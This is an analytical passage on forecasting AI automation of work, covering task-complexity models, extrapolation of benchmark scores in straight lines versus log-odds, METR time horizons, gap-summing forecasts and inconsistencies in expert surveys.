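### An automation frontier moving through tasks

The model in Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, gives one answer to when AI would be able to do any new task. They rank tasks by complexity, meaning the amount of computing a machine needs to do them. AI can do every task up to a frontier, I, which grows exponentially as computing gets cheaper. If Φ(I) is the share of tasks no more complex than I, the remaining share is

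1 − Φ(I).

What happens next depends on whether tasks have a maximum complexity. In the version without a maximum, the remaining share is proportional to I^(−λ), where a smaller λ means that more of the work is very complex. If λ is 0.5, each fourfold increase in I halves the remaining share. The share never reaches zero, because there is always a more complex task.

In the version with a maximum, the frontier reaches that maximum in finite time, and AI can then do everything people can. Korinek and Suh simulate this by having the remaining share fall in a straight line to zero, over 20 years in one scenario and 5 in another. They based these periods on predictions by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, so the periods are assumptions, not findings. They set the starting share at 39% to match the share of national income that goes to workers, not by measuring tasks.

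In the version without a maximum, there are always harder tasks left to automate, but their share of the work still approaches zero. In Korinek and Suh's slowest scenario, that share shrinks by 1% a year, which would take it from 39% to about 14% in a century. If it shrank by 20% a year, it would be below 1% in 17 years.

It doesn't guarantee good wages either. With the numbers Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, wages eventually collapse if the remaining share shrinks by more than about 18% a year, because automation frees workers faster than the economy can build the machines that would make them scarce again. In the five-year scenario, wages collapse after about three years, while AI still cannot do some of the tasks, so low wages would not prove that AI could do everything.

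### The brain as a limit

The reason to assume a maximum is that a brain can do only a finite amount of computing. Suppose it does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second. A 40-year career of 2,000 hours a year lasts about 290 million seconds, so one person could not do a task that needed more than about 3 × 10²³ operations of their own thinking. Teams can do more, as can people who build on earlier generations' writing, but any finite number of people working for a finite time still has a limit.

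This is a good argument that human tasks have a maximum complexity, if we measure complexity by how much computing the brain does. But Korinek and Suh's frontier depends on how much computing a machine needs, which could be far more if engineers don't know the brain's methods. If Erdil is right that leading AI systems already use at least as much computation as a brain, matching the brain's computing power hasn't been enough to pass the limit. Finding better methods might take a few years or many, and we can't tell which from the size of the brain.

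Even if tasks had a maximum complexity, it would not be possible to list them all. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10¹²⁰⁰ different sequences of 300 words. Nearly all are nonsense, but the ones that make sensible memos are still far too many to write down, and typing any one of them takes little computing. People could likewise keep inventing tasks forever without any of them being harder than today's hardest task.

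If AI had passed the limit, nobody would need a complete list, because AI could do every new task as soon as someone thought of it. But this would be hard to confirm. Testers can only try tasks that someone has described. Success on the most complex of these would show that AI can do the others only if the complexity that testers measure is what makes tasks hard for AI. The researchers who in 2016 expected machines to fold laundry before they could write simple programs were wrong about which task was harder for AI.

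### Work that people want a person to do

People may keep some work even if AI can do all of it. The economist Daniel Susskind gives three reasons, one of which is comparative advantage. If Lionel Messi were also the world's fastest knitter, he should still leave the knitting to others, because knitting would take time away from football. Likewise, if there aren't enough machines to do everything, it may make sense to use them where their lead over people is greatest and leave the rest to people. Susskind cautions that the wages for this work might be too low to live on.

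A second reason is that customers may prefer a person. Chess has become very popular since Deep Blue beat Kasparov, because people like to watch other people play. A third is that people may think it wrong to leave some decisions, such as sentencing a criminal, to a machine. Susskind expects these preferences to become harder to maintain as AI improves. A patient who now insists on a human doctor might change her mind if an AI system were much better at diagnosis.

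None of the three reasons shows a limit on what AI can do. If a minister would accept the policy analyst's briefing but reject an identical one from AI, the analyst keeps the task while that preference lasts, even though AI already meets the standard for the content. Anyone calculating the remaining share has to exclude such tasks or state that the standard requires a person to do the work.

Empathy is harder to classify. Susskind separates understanding what someone feels from feeling it with them, and thinks AI has made great progress on the first and none on the second. A dying patient may want company from someone who feels for her. If a machine cannot feel, it cannot give her that, whatever it says. Susskind treats this as a preference, but satisfying it also requires something AI may be unable to do.

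Future counts of new jobs will combine work that AI does badly with work that customers prefer a person to do. The Census Bureau added "drama therapist" to its index in 2018, and Autor and colleagues class it as new work that did not come from new technology. If many more people work as drama therapists in 2040, this could be because AI is bad at drama therapy or because patients prefer a human therapist. To find out which, researchers would have to test AI on the therapy itself.

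## From the share left to the time left

Suppose tests show that 36% of the policy analyst's work, the top of her range, is left to automate, and her employer wants to know when AI will be able to do it. He can't tell from the 36% alone, because a year ago the share could have been 37% or 60%. With measurements from two dates, he could calculate a rate of change and project it forward, but his answer would depend on how he projects it.

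### Extending a score

On the Remote Labor Index, the test built from finished freelance projects, the best automation rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to about 16% in July 2026, or 1.7 percentage points a month. If it keeps rising by that many points each month, it will reach 90% after another 44 months, in March 2030.

A straight line is an odd shape for a score, since this one would pass 100% six months later. Forecasters often extend the log-odds instead. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds:

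ln(p/(1 − p)).

A score of 50% has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. The index's log-odds rose by 2.0 in eight months, from −3.7 to −1.7. Another rise of 2.0 would take the index from 16% to 59%, and one more would take it to 91%. At this rate, the index would reach 90% after about 15 months, in October 2027. The path is S-shaped because the same step in log-odds adds more percentage points in the middle of the scale than at either end. The index would approach 100% but never reach it.

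A score would follow an S-shape if AI's ability rose steadily and most projects were of medium difficulty, with a few very easy and a few very hard. Nobody has shown that the index's projects are spread this way. Both dates illustrate the arithmetic and are not forecasts.

We can already check these projections against a newer score. According to *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026), Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November 2026 and reported a score of 41.3%. In July, the straight line projected 23% by that date and the log-odds projected 35%, so both were too slow. The table uses the new score to project when the index would reach 90%.

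| Scores used | Straight line | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 (2.5%) and July 2026 (16%) | March 2030 | October 2027 |
| October 2025 (2.5%) and November 2026 (41.3%) | February 2028 | August 2027 |
| July 2026 (16%) and November 2026 (41.3%) | July 2027 | July 2027 |

The agreement in the last row is a coincidence. These dates also depend on very few models. The next best score Hinchcliffe gives is 21.3%, for Anthropic's Opus 5.5. If Anthropic had held back Fable 5.2, the straight line from October 2025 would have reached 90% in August 2030, two and a half years later than the date in the table. The rise up to July was just as uneven. Before that month's results, the record on the leaderboard kept by Scale Labs was 4.17%. Nearly nine-tenths of the increase therefore came from a single round of testing, in which the tools had changed as well as the models.

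Hinchcliffe also notes that the score has doubled about every three months, but warns against assuming that pace will continue. Two more doublings would put the score at 165%.

A score close to zero is even less useful for judging the time left. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.5%. Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard set-up. Someone who saw the March score might reasonably have guessed that the test would last for years. Fable 5.2 has since raised the record to 79%, according to the newsletter writer thezvi in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. The log-odds of the record score rose by about 1 a month up to September and by less than 0.4 a month after that, so a forecast that extended the earlier trend from September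 would have been too high.

Scores are comparable only if they come from the same kind of test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, but in a run where it had extra tools for managing its context. Part of the improvement over the 0.5% from March therefore came from the tools.

Epoch AI's tests of its own work are easy to misread in a similar way. Early in 2026, one of its researchers judged that none of AI's attempts at three pieces of his work were good enough to use. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best models scored 65% on average on tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. The first test counts usable results and the second counts marks on a rubric, so together they don't show a rise from 0% to 65% in eight months. A research plan could earn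 65% of the marks and still be useless if the missing marks were for choosing a sensible question.

### One task at a time or all together

An average score doesn't show whether AI is finishing tasks one after another or getting slightly better at all of them. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, by Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT FutureTech (2026), investigates this question and describes two patterns. In a crashing wave, AI goes from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding on a narrow set of tasks in a short time. In a rising tide, it improves gradually on a broad range of tasks.

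They began with O*NET tasks for which GPT-4 estimated that a language model would cut the time needed by at least 10%. They collected one or two examples of each of 6,648 of these tasks, and five models from a pool of 41 attempted each example. People with experience of the work then rated the answers from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would see them, giving more than 60,000 ratings in total. A 7 means that the manager could use the answer without edits but it would be only just good enough, an 8 means that it matches an average worker's answer, and a 9 means that it is better.

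| Standard, with no edits | Success rate, all models tested | Projection for the best models by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| At least just good enough | 60% | 88% to 97% |
| At least as good as an average worker's | 49.7% | 85% to 96% |
| Better than an average worker's | 27% | 78% to 91% |

If AI progress came in crashing waves, success should fall steeply as tasks get longer, with a group of tasks at the edge about to tip from failure to success. Mertens and colleagues fitted the equation

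log-odds of success = α + β log₁₀ T,

where T is how long the task takes a person. They found a β of −0.27. From a success rate of 60%, making the task ten times as long lowers the rate only to about 53%. For a set of research and programming tasks that METR had used, they calculated a β of −1.08, which would lower the rate from 60% to about 34%. They considered whether errors in the workers' estimates of task length could have flattened their own curve, and found that the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the difference.

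Newer models did better than older ones by about the same amount on short and long tasks. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate rose from 60% to just over 70% on tasks that take a person an hour and a half. Success rates differed between fields, from 49.8% in legal work to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair (where only tasks involving some text were included). In about half of the fields, task length had no statistically detectable effect on success.

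The study is good evidence that AI is improving at long tasks as well as short ones, but weaker evidence that it is improving gradually at each task. Suppose that every year AI goes from never to always succeeding at another 8% of four-hour tasks, and the same happens at all other lengths. The curve would be just as flat and would rise just as smoothly, but each worker would see AI go suddenly from failing to succeeding at each of her tasks. To distinguish these cases, someone would have to follow many attempts at the same task over successive models, but the study had at most two examples of each task.

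If a task counts as done only when AI succeeds at least 95% of the time, two lists of tasks with the same 70% average success rate can have different shares of work left. On one list, AI always does 70% of the tasks and never does the others, so 30% remain. On the other, it does every task seven times out of ten, so all of them remain. If the success rates on the second list then rise at the pace that Mertens and colleagues measured, about 0.35 in log-odds a year, the share left stays at 100% for six years and then drops to zero. A count of finished tasks would show no progress during those six years.

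In March 2026, using more than 17,000 ratings, Mertens and colleagues projected success rates of 80% to 95% by 2029 at the lowest standard. Their July version projects 88% to 97% by 2030. They call these fast scenarios because they assume that progress continues at its recent pace, but developers may not be able to keep increasing computing power as they have. On the other hand, their data stop in the third quarter of 2025, so they include none of the models released in 2026.

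The tasks in the MIT study were also easier than the same tasks at work. The prompt supplied all the information a model needed, answers could be no longer than 700 words, and no task required the model to open files or talk to anyone over several turns. That may partly explain why scores on the Remote Labor Index rose at such a different pace. They rose by 2.0 log-odds in eight months, about eight times as fast as in the MIT study. Under the same method of extrapolation, a score would rise from 70% to 90% in about five months at the index's pace and in nearly four years at the MIT study's.

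Epoch AI has studied the same question using benchmark scores. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and a single common factor, which could be called general capability, accounts for much of the difference between models. This favours the view that AI becomes able to do many tasks at around the same time. If each task required a separate ability, a model's score in mathematics would not help predict how well it could program.

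But AI can improve at several tasks together and still master them years apart. To reach 90%, a test score of 7% has to rise three and a half times as far in log-odds as a score of 70%. A common factor can also arise because developers give each new model more computing power and better training, which raises most scores at once without making them depend on one another.

Progress from a single release can also be uneven across tasks. Fable 5.2 scored nearly twice as high as Opus 5.5 on the Remote Labor Index. On a benchmark of legal work, the best score by an Anthropic model rose only from 6.4% to 7.2% in figures collected by thezvi, and on one programming benchmark Fable 5.2 scored 85.6%, down from 91.2% for Opus 5.5. Extending the average trend would therefore overestimate progress in legal work and underestimate it in freelance design.

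### Measuring AI by the length of tasks

Some forecasters estimate how difficult a task AI can do, rather than the share of work left to automate. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. It times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software and AI research. An AI system then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve of its success rate against task length. The system's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate, usually 50%.

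A time horizon, unlike a percentage, has no upper limit, so a forecaster can keep extending it. Going from 10 hours to 160, about a month of full-time work, takes four doublings. At METR's older estimate of one doubling every seven months, that would take 28 months. At more recent estimates of about four months, such as the one in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), it would take 16. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) puts the recent pace at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, but expects it to slow in 2026 or 2027. Developers have been rapidly increasing the computing they use for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and they can't keep doing so once it takes up a large part of their total computing.

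Nobody can currently check whether AI has reached 160 hours. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) says that most of the original tasks take people eight hours or less and that the best models could already complete many of them. METR was building longer tasks, but in May 2026 it still described measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. Longer tasks take a lot of human work to calibrate. For 20 tasks of 160 hours, each done by two people, METR would need 6,400 hours of skilled work, more than three years of one person's time, before testing any AI system.

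People who follow these measurements closely have also had trouble predicting them. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a forecaster who works at METR looks back at predictions for 2026 made on 14 January. Within weeks, the predictions about software engineering seemed much too conservative.

A doubling time can also be misleading, because it depends on the slope of the curve as well as on how fast AI improves. Let success rates rise by δ in log-odds each year. To keep the success rate fixed, log₁₀ T can then grow by

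δ/|β|

a year. With the MIT study's figures, 0.35 divided by 0.27 is 1.3, so the length of task that AI can do at a given success rate grows twentyfold in a year and doubles in less than three months. With METR's slope of −1.08, exactly the same improvement in log-odds would give a doubling time of about 11 months. Mertens and colleagues make this point themselves and prefer to measure progress by success rates. Their own two versions illustrate it. Between March and July their doubling time fell from 3.8 months to 2.7, while the yearly gain in success rates hardly changed, from 8 to 11 percentage points in the first version to 7.9 to 10 in the second.

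The required success rate matters too. In the MIT data, the best models reached a 70% success rate on tasks of an hour and a half by late 2025, but the longest tasks they could do at an 80% success rate never exceeded about five minutes.

A time horizon makes no sense for some kinds of work. The Center for AI Safety considered calculating one for the Remote Labor Index but decided against it, because models did no worse on the projects that had taken people longer. If the curve of success rate against project length is flat, it may never cross 50%, or may cross it at a meaningless length.

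Even a reliable horizon wouldn't be enough to predict when the policy analyst's work will be fully automated. Her employer would also need to know how her hours divide between short and long tasks, and whether tasks are hard for AI because of their length.

### Adding up the gaps

Another approach is to list what AI lacks, estimate how long each gap will take to close, and add up the times. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic did this in a forecast published with *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress. They wanted to know when AI could do the programming work of the best engineers in AI research, but faster and at low cost. They started from the date when AI would master RE-Bench, a benchmark of research engineering tasks, and then added time for these gaps:

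- Time horizon: finishing projects that take people a long time.
- Engineering complexity: working in large, complicated codebases.
- Feedback loops: making progress when nobody supplies a score or a correction.
- Parallel projects: handling several projects that affect one another.
- Specialisation: learning skills particular to leading AI companies.
- Cost and speed: doing the work cheaply and quickly enough.
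- Other gaps: an allowance for difficulties that they had not thought of.

Because the duration of each gap is very uncertain, they gave each one a range of possible values and combined the ranges by simulation.

This method has an advantage over extrapolating a single benchmark score because it makes the forecaster say what AI still cannot do. A reader who thinks AI will soon cope with large codebases can shorten the time estimate for that item and leave the others alone. The method also addresses the objection that a benchmark is simpler than a job, by counting the difference as more work for AI developers.

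Adding up the months needed to close each gap gives the right total only if each entry counts just the extra months needed after the earlier gaps have closed. Suppose AI needs 12 months to learn the policy analyst's preferences, 8 to find facts that nobody has pointed out, and 10 to negotiate. The total is 30 months if developers work on these one after another, but only 12 if they work on all three at once. The total would also be less than 30 months if better memory solved most of the second problem as well as the first. The common factor in benchmark scores suggests that one improvement often helps with several problems.

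The allowance for unknown gaps is the hardest entry to justify, for the same reason that coverage is hard to estimate. If the 30 months make up 80% of the real delay, the forecaster should add 7.5 months. If they make up half, she should add 30. Even a rough guess is better than leaving the entry out, because she would then be assuming that the list is complete.

### Asking experts how far there is to go

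Around 2012, the economist Robin Hanson tried to avoid both benchmarks and lists by asking AI researchers how far their own subfield had come in the previous 20 years, as a fraction of the distance to human-level ability. He reasoned that people know the history of their own field better than the future of AI in general. The typical answer from about a dozen researchers was 5% to 10%, and most had not noticed any acceleration.

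If a field covers 10% of the distance in 20 years, the other 90% takes 180 years at the same pace. If it covers 5%, the remaining 95% takes 380 years. The implied completion dates therefore run from the 2190s to the 2390s.

For some subfields those dates already look badly wrong. By 2025, GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing on the ability test by Hendrycks and colleagues. An error of well over a century is hard to explain by definitions, even if the test is too easy or the researchers meant something more demanding by human-level ability. The dates may prove more accurate for fields such as robotics. The researchers may have been right about the past 20 years but wrong to assume that the next 20 would bring the same amount of progress.

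Other surveys have asked directly what share of work AI can do. In 2018 Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed 203 people at three machine learning conferences. According to Epoch AI's review, respondents thought AI could already automate about 20% of tasks and expected this to reach about 60% in ten years. Individual ten-year forecasts ranged from 10% to 100%.

In 2028, we won't be able to tell whether the survey's respondents were right, because the survey did not define "automatable" or specify what the percentages were percentages of. Counting the O*NET tasks that AI can speed up would give a very different answer from counting the working hours that need no human.

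Their answers also show that projecting in log-odds doesn't always give an earlier date than projecting in percentage points. A straight line from 20% in 2018 through 60% in 2028 reaches 90% in the middle of 2035. The log-odds projection reaches 90% in 2038, because the odds rise sixfold in the first ten years, from 1 to 4 up to 3 to 2, and another sixfold rise brings them to 9 to 1. Log-odds gave the earlier date on the Remote Labor Index because that score started near the bottom, where equal steps in log-odds add fewer points than they do later.

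AI Impacts has run larger surveys, in which the forecasts for tasks and for occupations contradict each other. In 2023 it asked some researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for all tasks and by 2116 for all occupations. In the 2022 survey, the dates were 2060 and 2164.

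These answers cannot both be right. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could also do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, and it could be earlier, since some tasks may not belong to any occupation. But it was 69 years later in the 2023 survey and 104 years later in the 2022 survey.

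The work of choosing a job's tasks and combining the results doesn't explain the inconsistency between the researchers' answers, because those activities are themselves tasks and the first question was about every task. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual need have contradicted himself. But this explains little of the inconsistency, because AI Impacts assigned the questions at random and the two groups should therefore have held similar views.

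The most likely explanation is that the two questions made people think of different things. Before giving a date for all occupations, the researchers considered particular ones. Epoch AI reports that in the 2022 survey, the median forecast was 10 years for truck drivers and retail salespeople, and 80 years for the last occupation to become automatable. When asked to name that last occupation, researchers suggested nurses, therapists, politicians, chief executives, philosophers and AI researchers. Someone who has just pictured a therapist with a patient may well give a later date than someone asked about "every task", which doesn't bring a particular person to mind.

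We therefore can't tell from the surveys which of the two dates is closer to what AI researchers believe. In 2023, an employer would have planned for even odds of full automation within 24 years if he had read only the answers about tasks, and within 93 years if he had read only the answers about occupations.
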